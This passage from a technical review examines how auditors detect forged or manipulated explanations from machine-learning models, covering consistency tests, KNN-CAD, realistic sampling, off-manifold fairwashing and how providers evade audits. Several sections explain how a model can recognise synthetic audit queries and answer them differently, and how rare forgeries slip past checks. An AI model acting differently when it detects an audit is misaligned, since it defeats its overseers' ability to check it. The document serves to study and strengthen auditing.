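The auditor used 35 reference models, which differed in the number and size of their layers and in the amount of training data. On the film reviews, both tests were reliable at noise strengths of 0.8 and above. At lower strengths, they missed at least the forgery that was hardest to detect. On the abstracts, both tests needed somewhat more noise to be reliable. The ConsistencyChecker was much better than the UsefulnessChecker at detecting omissions, and Schneider and colleagues report that it reliably caught even small ones.

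A noise strength of 0.8 is a lot. The typical error in an attribution is then 46% of its true value. Schneider and colleagues' analysis of the ConsistencyChecker explains why smaller distortions can pass. Let *a* be the honest attribution of a word and *m* its average among the reference models. Noise of strength *k* changes the expected squared difference from (*a* − *m*)² to

$$(a - m)^2 + \frac{a^2 k^2}{3}$$

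The first term is present even if the provider is honest, because no imitation is exact. The auditor notices the noise only if the second term is large compared with the first. More accurate imitations make the first term smaller, so the auditor can detect weaker noise.

Omitting a feature sets its reported attribution to zero, so the squared difference changes from (*a* − *m*)², which is nearly zero if the imitations are accurate, to *m*². Because of the square, hiding one feature with an attribution of 2 is twice as conspicuous as hiding two features with attributions of 1. This test is therefore less likely to catch a provider who spreads a forbidden influence over many weak features.

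An omission even makes an explanation look more normal whenever *m* has the same sign as *a* but is less than half as large. Suppose many of the lender's applicants live in areas where nearly everybody belongs to the same group. The reference models might then reproduce most decisions by using postcode and give group an attribution of only −1 for B. The true value, −3, is 2 away from this, but a false report of 0 is only 1 away. So the test can fail because the auditor's models reproduce the lender's decisions by weighting the features differently. A lender bound by the sum rule would have to put the missing −3 elsewhere in the explanation, which could reveal the omission, but Schneider and colleagues' forger just deleted the attributions.

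Detection depends heavily on the choice of reference models. In the experiments, it was easier when the models differed only in their training data than when their layers differed too. Similar models deviate in similar ways, so a forgery stands out more easily. But a narrow set of references also makes the auditor more likely to mistake an honest provider with a different kind of model for a forger. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem, because the provider's model and the references were all convolutional networks based on the same design. Schneider and colleagues conclude that, without labelled examples, detection works only when the manipulation is severe or the auditor knows a lot about the provider's type of model.

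### How often the ConsistencyChecker accuses honest providers

The test's last step is to turn the provider's deviation into a probability. Schneider and colleagues calculate the mean μ of the reference models' deviations and a measure of their spread, which for *J* models is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{J}\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(d(M_j) - \mu\big)^2}$$

The result is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ exceeds the absolute difference between the provider's deviation and μ. A value such as 0.05 is treated as a sign that deception is likely.

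The printed formulas have two problems. First, the standard deviation has 1/*J* in front of the root instead of the usual 1/√*J*. With 35 models, this makes σ about six times too small, so ordinary differences look unusually large. Second, the auditor takes the absolute difference, which counts deviations on both sides of the mean as suspicious, but the formula includes the probability of only one side, which halves the result.

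In the loan example, the four deviations have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, but the printed formula gives 0.015.

| Explanation of B's refusal | As printed | Usual standard deviation, one side | Usual standard deviation, both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest letter, (2, 1, −3) | 0.0004 | 0.048 | 0.096 |
| Any of the four reference models | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Forged letter, (2, −2, 0) | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

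With a limit of 0.05, the printed formula flags the honest letter and all four of the auditor's own models. Correcting the standard deviation stops it from flagging the models, but it still flags the honest letter unless the other correction is also made. The honest letter gets a low value because it exactly equals the average, which is an unusually close match.

The same reasoning gives the false-alarm rate for 35 reference models if an honest provider's deviation is normally distributed with the same mean and spread as theirs. At a limit of 0.05, the rate is 78% with the printed formula, 10% with the usual standard deviation, and 5% with both corrections.

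The mistake in the standard deviation may be only in the printed formula. With that formula, the test would flag most honest explanations, and therefore most weak forgeries too. Schneider and colleagues report that weak forgeries went undetected, which suggests that their software used the usual standard deviation. In that case their detection results still hold, but an auditor who programs the test from the paper would get a very different test.

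Even the corrected formula doesn't guarantee a rate of 5%. The average used for comparison includes the reference models but not the provider's model. With 35 reference models, this alone makes an honest provider's expected deviation about 6% larger than a reference model's. Squared differences can't be negative, so their distribution may be too lopsided for the normal curve to fit well. The reference models also learn from the provider's decisions, while the provider's own model presumably learned from real outcomes, such as which customers repaid their loans, so its honest explanations may differ from those of every reference model.

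Schneider and colleagues don't report how often their test flags honest explanations. An auditor could measure this by training substitutes for the provider's model, reporting their explanations honestly, and running the whole test on each. With 100 substitutes and 35 reference models for each, the auditor would have to train 3,600 models, which is feasible for small networks but would take a lot of compute for large ones.

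### Training a detector on known forgeries

An auditor who has examples of honest and forged explanations can train a classifier to tell them apart. Schneider and colleagues trained convolutional networks on texts with their reported decisions and explanations. They labelled each example as truthful or deceptive and included three kinds of deception: a true decision with a false explanation, a false decision with an explanation that supports it, and a false decision with a false explanation.

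For very slight distortions, the detectors' accuracy rarely exceeded 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Once the distortions passed a certain strength, accuracy was over 90% for every kind of deception. The detectors often still did better than guessing when 32% of the training labels were wrong. They did worst on true decisions with slightly noisy explanations. In that case, accuracy was close to guessing even on the training data, so the networks had not learned to recognise distorted attributions.

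The good results for false decisions are weak evidence that the detectors can judge explanations, because Schneider and colleagues used only texts that the truthful model had classified correctly. Every false decision was therefore also wrong, such as a glowing review reported as negative. A detector that has learned to recognise positive reviews can spot this without using the explanation. This may be why the smaller of their two networks did better than the larger on false decisions with supporting explanations. Spotting wrong decisions in this way doesn't help an auditor in lending, who needs to know whether the stated reasons are true.

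The auditor needs examples of false reasons to train a detector. Providers don't label their forgeries, so the auditor would have to make its own. A detector trained on forgeries made with deleted words and random noise may not recognise other kinds, such as the forged letter to B, in which the −3 has moved to tenure.

If 1% of all explanations were forged and a detector correctly classified 90% of the forged ones and 90% of the honest ones, only about 8% of the explanations it flagged would be forged.

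### Asking human readers

Schneider and colleagues also tested whether people notice deception. They recruited 200 people in the US through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw 25 film reviews classified as positive or negative, with the words that supposedly supported the classification highlighted. Some classifications were the model's own. Others were reversed, with highlighting that supported the reversed classification, so participants might see either the praise or the complaints highlighted in the same review. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the classification was correct.

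Schneider and colleagues excluded people who spent less than five seconds per question or gave the same answer every time, which left 140 participants and 3,500 answers. The mean rating was 3.74 for true classifications and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference was only 0.16 points but statistically significant (p = 0.008), so the participants as a group noticed some difference between the two. However, they still agreed with reversed classifications on average. With a quarter as many participants, the same difference would have had a p-value of about 0.18.

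The participants could read the full review and judge it for themselves, whereas an applicant who gets a letter from a lender has nothing comparable to read. The study therefore gives little reason to expect that applicants would notice forged reasons on their own. It doesn't test whether they would notice after comparing letters, because each participant judged one review at a time and was asked about the classification, not the explanation.

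Language models can now write explanations in full sentences, which may be more persuasive than highlighted words. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

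## Experiments in which the auditor queries the model around real data points

Schneider and colleagues' auditor had to work with the explanations that the provider sent. An auditor who can query the model can run LIME or SHAP itself, so the provider cannot alter the explanations directly. But both methods query the model on synthetic neighbours of a real person's data point, and a manipulated model may respond differently to those than to real people's data.

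*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tests for this by comparing the model's answers to synthetic inputs with its answers to the most similar real ones. The check doesn't use attributions, but it belongs among the neighbour checks because LIME and SHAP calculate attributions entirely from such answers. It wouldn't expose the forged letter (2, −2, 0), because that lender changed only the report and its model treats real and synthetic inputs the same way.

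### Scoring a single answer

The auditor starts with trusted data, which are real cases it has gathered itself. It submits each case to the model and records the decision. Because the cases are real, even a manipulated model should treat them like ordinary applicants. The auditor needs only the decisions and does not need to know the scores or the type of model.

Carmichael and Scheirer's scoring method, KNN-CAD, then finds the trusted cases nearest to each query. It separates the neighbours that received the same decision as the query from those that received the opposite one, and summarises the distances on each side in a single number, such as their average. The score is

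$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

A low score is suspicious. If one side is empty, its distance counts as infinite, so the score is 1 when all the neighbours received the same decision as the query and 0 when none did.

Suppose the explanation software creates a synthetic neighbour of B with an income of 2.1, a tenure of 2 and group 1. The original loan model scores it 3.2, which is a refusal. A manipulated model that classifies the query as synthetic drops the group penalty and scores it 6.2, which is an approval. The five nearest trusted applicants, measured by the sum of the differences in each feature, all belong to the group.

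| Applicant | Income, tenure | Score | Decision | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (2, 2) | 3.0 | refused | 0.1 |
| C | (2.2, 1.9) | 3.3 | refused | 0.2 |
| D | (1.9, 2.1) | 2.9 | refused | 0.3 |
| E | (2.4, 2.3) | 4.1 | approved | 0.6 |
| F | (1.8, 1.5) | 2.1 | refused | 0.8 |

The refused neighbours are 0.35 away on average and the approved one is 0.6 away, so the honest answer scores 0.6/0.95, or 0.63. The manipulated answer scores 0.37. Other ways of summarising the distances give different results.

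| Summary of the distances | Honest answer (refused) | Manipulated answer (approved) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Median | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Maximum | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The main experiments used 15 neighbours and the maximum, which gets this case wrong. The maximum always assigns the greater distance to the side with the farthest neighbour, so the honest answer loses points because F, whom the lender also refused, is far from the query. If all the neighbours agree, the four summaries give the same scores. Such agreement was probably common in the experiments, where each model based its decisions on a single feature. For a lender whose cut-off separates similar applicants, the minimum or median would be a better choice. The minimum also did best overall when Carmichael and Scheirer compared summaries on one dataset.

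The auditor also scores the trusted cases and sets the threshold for suspicion at the 10th percentile of their scores, so about one trusted case in ten counts as suspicious. In the printed procedure, each trusted case is also its own nearest neighbour. Because it agrees with itself, the threshold can be too high, and more than 10% of honest answers to new cases may fall below it.

### From scores to a verdict on the model

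A low score proves little, because real applicants near the cut-off also get low scores. The auditor therefore holds back some of the trusted cases, uses LIME or SHAP to generate synthetic neighbours around them, and scores both sets against the remaining trusted data.

Carmichael and Scheirer compare the areas under the two cumulative distributions of scores. For scores between 0 and 1, this area is 1 minus the average, so the comparison amounts to

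$$\Delta = \bar{s}_{\text{real}} - \bar{s}_{\text{synthetic}}$$

If the real cases average 0.92 and the synthetic ones 0.62, Δ is 0.30. The auditor calls the model manipulated if Δ reaches a chosen limit.

The experiments used German Credit and two other datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Florida, and Communities and Crime contains social and police statistics on US communities. The manipulated models based their decisions on race, gender or the share of white residents for real cases, and on one or two harmless features for queries they classified as synthetic. The honest models applied the same discriminatory rules to every input.

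| Data | Explanation method | Δ, honest model | Δ, manipulated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Carmichael and Scheirer report that limits from 0.00 to 0.12 for SHAP, and from 0.11 to 0.12 for LIME, catch all ten manipulated cases and raise no false alarms in the six honest ones. Even if the cases were independent, these results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 39% and a detection rate as low as 74%, each at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than these bounds suggest, because the cases come from only three datasets and the researchers derived the limits from the same results.

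For LIME, the gap is also no wider than the random variation between runs. Carmichael and Scheirer repeated the experiment ten times and found a standard deviation of 0.01 for both the honest COMPAS model and the manipulated Communities and Crime models. If the variation is normally distributed, the rounded figures imply that a limit of 0.115 would falsely flag the honest model in about 31% of runs and miss each manipulated model equally often. For SHAP, a limit of 0.06 is about six standard deviations from the closest results on either side.

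LIME does worse because it adds random noise to every feature, which often creates unrealistic inputs. Even an honest model may answer these differently from how it answers for the nearest real people. How often this happens depends on the dataset, so a single limit suits all datasets poorly. The auditor could instead train honest models on its trusted data, calculate Δ for each, and compare the provider's value with theirs using a conformal p-value. This would also give a false-alarm rate for more ordinary models, such as a realistic credit model, which has a more complicated boundary than the one-feature rules that all the honest models in the experiment followed.

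The check needs little data compared with many of the others. On COMPAS, KNN-CAD's scores were almost as accurate with a tenth of the data, which is at most about 600 people. Δ became steady after about 1,000 synthetic queries, whereas explaining every test case takes millions. The auditor also doesn't have to train any neural networks, whereas Schneider and colleagues' auditor had to train 35. However, the trusted cases must be real and representative, and Carmichael and Scheirer admit that they can be expensive or difficult to collect. They also advise the auditor to limit the rate of queries and alternate between neighbourhoods, since a long series of near-copies of one person would reveal the audit.

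### Removing suspect queries before explaining

The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation. LIME or SHAP generates synthetic neighbours of the person as usual, and KNN-CAD scores the model's answers to these queries. The auditor discards every query that scores at or below the threshold and generates replacements until enough queries score above it. LIME or SHAP then computes the explanation from the remaining queries.

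Carmichael and Scheirer used a rank correlation to measure how well explanations identified the features that the hidden rule used. Their printed formula also divides the correlation by the number of features. This would limit the result to 0.01 for data with 100 features, such as Communities and Crime, so the reported values must come from a version without the division. Even without the division, a perfect explanation doesn't reach 1. If the rule uses one of seven features and the explanation ranks it first, with no ties, the correlation is 0.61. The figures are therefore useful only for comparison with each other.

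| Data | Method | Honest model | Manipulated models | Manipulated models after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.31 | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.31 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.21 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.20, 0.31 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.29 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0.28, 0.26 |
| German Credit | SHAP | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.08 | 0.07, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.30 |

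The repair raised the correlation in all ten cases, usually to about the level of the honest model. In the last row the correlation rose far above that level, so the filtering must do more than undo the manipulation. The repair also changed the explanations of honest models. On Communities and Crime, their correlation fell from 0.21 to 0.16 with LIME and rose from 0.08 to 0.20 with SHAP.

A second measure, the mean squared difference between the repaired attributions and those of the honest model, was at most 0.05. This is weak evidence that the repair worked for Communities and Crime, because if one attribution out of 100 is wrong by 0.5 and the others are right, the mean squared difference is 0.0025, which rounds to 0.00. In one of the LIME cases on this dataset, the repair made the sensitive feature more prominent in second place but not in first.

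The filter also removes honest answers near the cut-off. In the example with five neighbours, the honest refusal scores 0.63 if the auditor averages the distances. This is below the threshold of 0.75 that the appendix lists for the repair, so the auditor would discard the refusal along with the manipulated approval. The auditor keeps only the queries where the model's answer matches those for nearby real cases. The repaired explanation therefore describes a smoothed version of the lender's decisions and may miss a rule that affects only a few people.

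### Making synthetic neighbours more realistic

The auditor can generate queries that a manipulated model is less likely to detect, rather than filter them after generation. Sarpong and Commey call this the remedy, and researchers have proposed several ways to do it.

Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, changed how SHAP fills in missing features. Ordinary SHAP gives every person in the background data the same weight. Their Neighbourhood SHAP gives a background person at distance *D* a weight proportional to

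$$e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$$

With a small σ, the filled-in values come almost entirely from people who resemble the applicant, so the mixtures look more like real people. The researchers tested Neighbourhood SHAP on COMPAS with a manipulated model that used race for real cases and an unrelated column for synthetic ones. On average over ten people, the unrelated column had no effect on Neighbourhood SHAP, and race received a larger share of the attributions than with ordinary SHAP.

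But comparing B only with similar people can hide the influence of group. Suppose the background consists of two applicants with B's income and tenure, one in the group and one outside it. For the original loan model, ordinary SHAP gives group an attribution of −1.5. Neighbourhood SHAP with σ = 0.5 gives the applicant outside the group only 1.8% of the weight, which shrinks the attribution to −0.05. Group still accounts for the whole explanation here, because nothing else differs. If the neighbours' incomes differed slightly from B's, income could easily look more important than group.

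Neighbourhood SHAP also gives each applicant a different baseline, because the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the local average. An auditor therefore can't rank applicants by their totals, as it could if they shared a baseline. The attributions can also differ in sign from those of ordinary SHAP. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues looked at an unusually hot day in data on bicycle rentals. Ordinary SHAP gave the temperature a positive attribution, because people rent more bicycles on warm days than on cold ones, but Neighbourhood SHAP gave it a negative one, because among hot days, rentals fell slightly as the temperature rose.

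In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) used data generators that learn which feature values tend to occur together. Ordinary SHAP might combine a large house with the price of a small one, and a manipulated model could recognise the combination as synthetic. A good generator would mostly pair large houses with high prices. The researchers tried three generators with LIME, SHAP and IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. They used the same three datasets as Carmichael and Scheirer and counted how often the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first. They also let the manipulated models train on the generators' output, since a real provider could do the same.

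A generator based on random forests worked best overall. With LIME, it exposed the sensitive feature much more often than the usual sampling did on COMPAS and German Credit, but not on Communities and Crime. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja suggest that this is because many features in that dataset are shares of a population that must add up to 1, and the generators probably don't reproduce that sum exactly. A poorly tuned generator could also make LIME easier to fool than usual, as happened with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network that generates data. IME was already fairly resistant without a generator.

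These methods produce better explanations but don't show whether the provider is manipulating them. An auditor could check by running SHAP with and without the generator. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja found almost no difference between the two for honest models, so a large difference would be a reason to suspect manipulation. The same comparison would work badly for LIME, whose explanations of honest models changed considerably with a generator. The researchers didn't test this as a way to detect manipulation.

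### Averaging explanations over neighbours

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues also propose Smoothed SHAP, which replaces each person's attributions with a weighted average of their neighbours' attributions. They prove an upper limit on how much these averages can differ between nearby people, which falls as the neighbourhood grows. They don't test the method against manipulation.

Suppose we average the letters sent to five applicants who are all identical to B. If four receive the honest letter (2, 1, −3) and one receives the forged letter (2, −2, 0), the average is (2, 0.4, −2.4), which is much closer to the honest letter than the forged one is. But if the lender sends the forged letter to all five, the average is still (2, −2, 0). Averaging would fail in a similar way if a manipulated model misled SHAP around every applicant.

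Averaging can also destroy evidence. The forged letter differs from the other four by 3 in tenure, which an auditor would notice. If the lender sends everybody the average, all five letters agree. An auditor should therefore compare the original explanations before averaging them. Averaging can mislead even when the explanations are honest. For one 42-year-old in the Adult data, ordinary SHAP gave age a positive attribution and education a negative one, and averaging over a wide enough neighbourhood reversed both signs.

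Tang and colleagues argue that smoothing alone isn't enough, because an earlier attack had succeeded against networks that already used smooth activation functions. They train a new model to imitate the original while keeping its explanations stable. For each training case, they create extra inputs by moving along the direction of the explanation, and then at right angles to it. The new model must give the same output before and after the sideways step, so its output should change mainly in the direction of the explanation. This helps an honest provider protect its model against outsiders who alter inputs, but an auditor can't use it to expose a dishonest provider, because the provider decides how to train the model.

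### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original COMPAS experiment on fooling LIME and SHAP and got nearly identical results. The manipulation worked better when the model recognised synthetic queries more accurately, as measured by the F1 score (1 is perfect). LIME's explanations deteriorated sharply above an F1 score of about 0.75, while SHAP's deteriorated gradually from about 0.5.

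Chauhan and colleagues then multiplied each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The combined explanations remained accurate up to an F1 score of about 0.75 and deteriorated more gradually after that. But they were tested only against models designed to fool LIME or SHAP separately, which Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge makes the comparison unfair. Multiplication also allows a provider who fools SHAP completely to hide a feature without fooling LIME. For example, if group has a LIME value of −3 and a SHAP value of 0, the product is 0.

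This experiment didn't include KNN-CAD. *Crushing the Evidence* (2026), a study of how to evade such audits, treats KNN-CAD as the state-of-the-art defence.

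## When a manipulated model passes the check

A check can fail even if the auditor has plenty of data and makes no mistakes. The manipulation may not affect what the check measures, or it may be so rare that the auditor never comes across it. It may affect only inputs that no real applicant has. A provider who knows how the check works can also design the manipulation to pass it. In their 2024 survey, Noppel and Wressnegger say there are few defences against attacks on explanations compared with attacks on predictions. They think the most pressing open question is what guarantees are possible at all.

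### The same change in every letter

Suppose the lender adds (+1, −1, 0) to every explanation, to make income look more important and tenure less. A's honest letter, (2, 1, 0), becomes (3, 0, 0), and B's, (2, 1, −3), becomes (3, 0, −3). The sum rule still holds because the +1 and −1 cancel. If *c* is the change, the difference between any two letters also stays the same:

$$(\phi(x) + c) - (\phi(x') + c) = \phi(x) - \phi(x')$$

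A test that uses only such differences therefore gives exactly the same result as it would for honest letters. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, its power is also 5%, and collecting more letters doesn't increase it. This applies to the distance between neighbours, the average spread within a neighbourhood and the permutation test for a difference between groups.

The ranks change in the lender's favour. If the lender adds (+10, −10, 0), income comes first, tenure second and group third in both letters. The rank correlation by size then rises from −0.50 to 1.00, so A's and B's letters look more consistent than honest letters would.

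Omission can have the same effect. If the lender measures each applicant against a baseline from their own group, A and B both receive (2, 1, 0), although honest letters to them would differ. A test that flags only unusually large differences is therefore less likely to flag this lender than an honest one.

Noppel and Wressnegger warn that protections against different attackers may conflict. The rule that similar inputs must get similar explanations is an example. It protects users from outsiders who tamper with inputs, but a provider can fully satisfy it by giving everyone the same explanation. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a measure of quality should not always prefer explanations that stay the same across inputs, because a model's behaviour can differ between inputs.

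The auditor can use a two-sided test to flag unusually small differences as well, but this either raises the false-alarm rate or makes unusually large differences harder to detect. If the auditor keeps the upper limit and adds a lower one with its own 5% false-alarm rate, the total rate doubles to 10%. For the regulator in the earlier example, who checks 9,900 honest sets, false alarms would rise from 495 to 990. The auditor can instead keep the total rate at 5% by allowing 2.5% on each side. If the statistic is normally distributed and a manipulation raises it by 2.5 standard deviations, the chance of detecting that manipulation then falls from 80% to 71%.

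A lower limit also fails if honest letters often match exactly, as they do on tenure when the model is linear. If more than 5% of the auditor's reference sets have a spread of 0, a provider who sends everyone the same letter gets a p-value above 0.05. The two-sided test cannot detect the constant (+1, −1, 0), because it leaves the spread unchanged.

### What outside knowledge adds

The auditor can detect the constant change if they know the baseline. The applicant (2, 1, 0) has the same tenure as the baseline applicant, so a reported −1 for tenure is false.

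SHAP usually compares each person with many background cases instead. If it fills in missing features from one background case at a time, swapping the person *x* and the background case *y* reverses the sign of each feature's attribution. Each feature's honest attributions therefore average exactly 0 over all the background cases. After the lender's change, income would average +1 and tenure −1. The lender could pass this check by moving the whole attribution of group to tenure in every letter, since the honest attributions of both features average 0. But A's and B's letters would then differ by 3 in tenure, which comparing neighbours would reveal.

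Comparing against reference models also reveals the constant change. In the earlier example with four reference models, B's altered letter has a deviation of 0.67, about 13 times the average for those models.

Another check compares groups of people instead of neighbours. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes it for surrogates, simple models that imitate a complicated one to explain it. If a surrogate is much less accurate for one group, the provider may be fairwashing, or making the model look fairer than it is. For example, the lender might explain all its decisions with the rule "we approve anyone whose 2 × income + tenure is at least 4". The rule is always right for applicants outside the group, but it is wrong for members who score at least 4 but less than 7. However, even an honest surrogate won't be equally accurate everywhere,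 and a dishonest provider could choose one that is equally inaccurate for both groups. According to the paper, fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general.

Subject knowledge can also help. A credit expert may expect a longer tenure to count in an applicant's favour and question a letter in which it doesn't. But an auditor who insists on plausible explanations may encourage providers to produce them. Noppel and Wressnegger point out that some developers already train models to give the explanations experts expect, which closely resembles manipulation. Nobody can be sure whether such a model has learned to use the right features or only to show them in its explanations. Rawal and colleagues similarly object to fixed "correct" explanations because these stay the same even if the model changes.

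Resubmitting B's file with group changed to 0 avoids these problems. The lender could hide the result only by changing its answers to the auditor, not by altering explanations.

### A lie in one letter out of a hundred

A provider may need to lie to only a few people. Suppose the auditor suspects a large set of applicants, and the lender has forged 1% of their letters. The probability that *n* random letters include at least one forgery is

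$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If 1% of the letters are forged, an auditor who picks 50 at random has a 39% chance of drawing at least one forged letter. The auditor needs 299 letters to reach 95%. If the set contains only 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom received forged letters, 258 letters are enough, because the auditor doesn't draw the same letter twice.

The check must also flag the forged letter. If it flags 80% of forged letters, the auditor has to test 373 letters, each against its own neighbours, for a 95% chance of flagging at least one forgery. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor can expect about 3 correct alarms and 18 false ones.

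The auditor could keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% by lowering the limit for each test to 0.05/373. For a normally distributed statistic, this reduces the power of each test from 80% to about 12% and the chance of flagging at least one forgery from 95% to 37%. A provider who forges letters rarely is therefore more likely to escape detection when the auditor guards against false accusations.

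Audits that measure the overall share of bad explanations have a similar weakness. In Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's framework, an audit with a tolerance of 1 percentage point can estimate this share as zero and still be within tolerance when the provider gives bad explanations to 1% of people. Reducing the tolerance to 0.1 points raises one part of the data requirement from about 10,000 cases to a million, ignoring constants.

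Even a few false answers can change the result of an audit. In an example from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, an auditor asks about 400 people, 200 from each of two groups. The provider needs to change only two answers to hide a gap of 1 percentage point in approval rates. The auditor includes five canaries, and the provider has an 80% chance of failing to recognise each one. In this case, the auditor detects the lie only 2% of the time.

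Choosing letters at random prevents the provider from predicting which ones the auditor will examine, but it doesn't make forgeries more common. Knowing the provider's motives can help more. Suppose all the forged letters went to refused group members who only just missed the cut-off, and these people make up 5% of the suspected set. One in five of their letters is then forged, so 14 random letters from this subgroup include a forgery 95% of the time. If the auditor picks the wrong subgroup, it will find nothing however many letters it reads, so it should keep part of the sample random. It can also look for incoherent pairs, which need no alarm limit and so don't become harder to recognise as the number of tests grows.

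### Freedom away from the data

Some manipulations change explanations without changing any decision about a real person. Suppose the lender also records each applicant's tax, which is always 40% of income. It could replace 2 × income in its score with 5 × tax, and every applicant would get the same score as before. But the gradient for income and tax would change from (2, 0) to (0, 5). Comparing real applicants can't show which gradient is correct, because any two who differ in income also differ in tax.

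Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. For any classifier, there is another that gives the same outputs on all the data but whose gradient explanations can be chosen almost arbitrarily. If the data have *D* features but vary in only *d* independent directions, the mean squared difference between the model's explanation and the one the provider wants is at most *d*/*D*, on a scale where no attribution exceeds 0.5 in size. For images with 1,000 pixels that vary in only 20 directions, the limit is 0.02.

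The manipulated image classifiers gave nearly the same chosen explanation for every picture, while their accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. Neighbouring pictures would therefore have very similar explanations, and a test that looks for excessive differences between them would not detect the manipulation.

Comparing explanations with the outputs for real neighbours wouldn't help either. If one applicant has an income of 2 and pays 0.8 in tax, and another has 2.1 and pays 0.84, both gradients correctly predict that their scores differ by 0.2.

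Anders and colleagues' repair uses the neighbours differently. It fits a flat surface through each case's nearest neighbours in the training data and keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along this surface. In the example, income and tax can change only together, in the ratio 1 to 0.4, so the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 5) both become (1.72, 0.69). Two models with the same outputs on all the data always have the same repaired gradient.

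A manipulator who knows about the repair can train a model to distort the repaired explanations directly. In tests, this worked much less well than distorting ordinary explanations. To make a repaired explanation very different, the manipulator has to change how the model treats real cases, and the auditor may notice that.

The repair requires access to gradients and enough real cases near each input. For one set of colour photographs, the neighbours were too far apart, so the researchers spent about 48 hours on four graphics processors training another network to learn the directions in which the photographs vary. The repair also can't separate the effects of features that always change together. If everyone in a postcode belongs to the group and nobody elsewhere does, a model that subtracts 3 points for group membership and nothing for postcode gets a repaired gradient of −1.5 for each.

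Using several explanation methods may not reveal the manipulation, because related methods can fail together. In Anders and colleagues' experiments, a single manipulated model produced misleading explanations under three gradient-based methods. Chauhan and colleagues combined LIME and SHAP, which are less closely related, but didn't test the combination against a model designed to fool both. Disagreement between methods is also weak evidence of manipulation, because it is common with unmanipulated models. For example, Rawal and colleagues explained the same diabetes prediction with four methods. SHAP gave the patient's body mass index a negative attribution, counting it against the diagnosis, whereas Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one.

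An auditor might instead change the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the output moves. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tried this on models manipulated to mislead LIME or SHAP, with mixed results. In one case, the explanation that named the protected feature scored 0.037 and the false one scored 0. In another, the false explanation scored higher, 0.035 to 0.006. Changed inputs may not resemble real ones, so the manipulation can affect this measurement too.

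Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, avoids artificial inputs by scoring an explanation on how accurately its top features predict the model's output from real data. They report that AXE can detect false explanations from models manipulated to mislead LIME and SHAP. For the loan lender, income and tenure alone can't predict the different decisions for A and B, so a letter that leaves out group should score badly if the data contain many such pairs. But AXE considers only which features come top, and A's top feature is income in both (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0). AXE would also give a good score to a letter that names postcode instead of group if the two are closely related.

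### A provider who knows the test

An auditor who announces the check in advance gives the provider time to prepare. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* studies a provider who recognises all the audit queries and sees them together before answering. Such a provider can pass if it knows what the auditor expects, so the paper proposes that the auditor secretly collect labelled cases and reject the provider's answers if too many contradict the labels.

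The experiments used census records and photographs of celebrities. The provider changed its answers with standard methods for making models fairer, which try to remove the gap between groups while changing as few answers as possible. It could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the auditor increased the number of cases from 100 to 5,000, the gap that the provider could hide shrank towards zero in the task of recognising whether somebody was smiling. In the three other settings, the provider could still hide some of the gap. Where even good models make many mistakes, a provider can pass off some of its false answers as ordinary errors.

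The auditor's limit on mistakes was the error rate of the most accurate model it had trained. This is strict, because an honest provider with a less accurate model would fail. The paper's theory rules out such false alarms by assuming that an honest provider's model always meets the auditor's expectations. In practice, raising the limit would protect honest providers but also let dishonest ones hide more.

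*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes an audit that the provider knows about, but without knowing which of its answers will be checked. The auditor and provider first agree on a large set of candidate inputs. The provider answers all of them and commits to its answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then retrieves a random selection with a cryptographic method that hides from the provider which answers were read. With 8 GiB of stored answers, reading one takes about 3.6 seconds.

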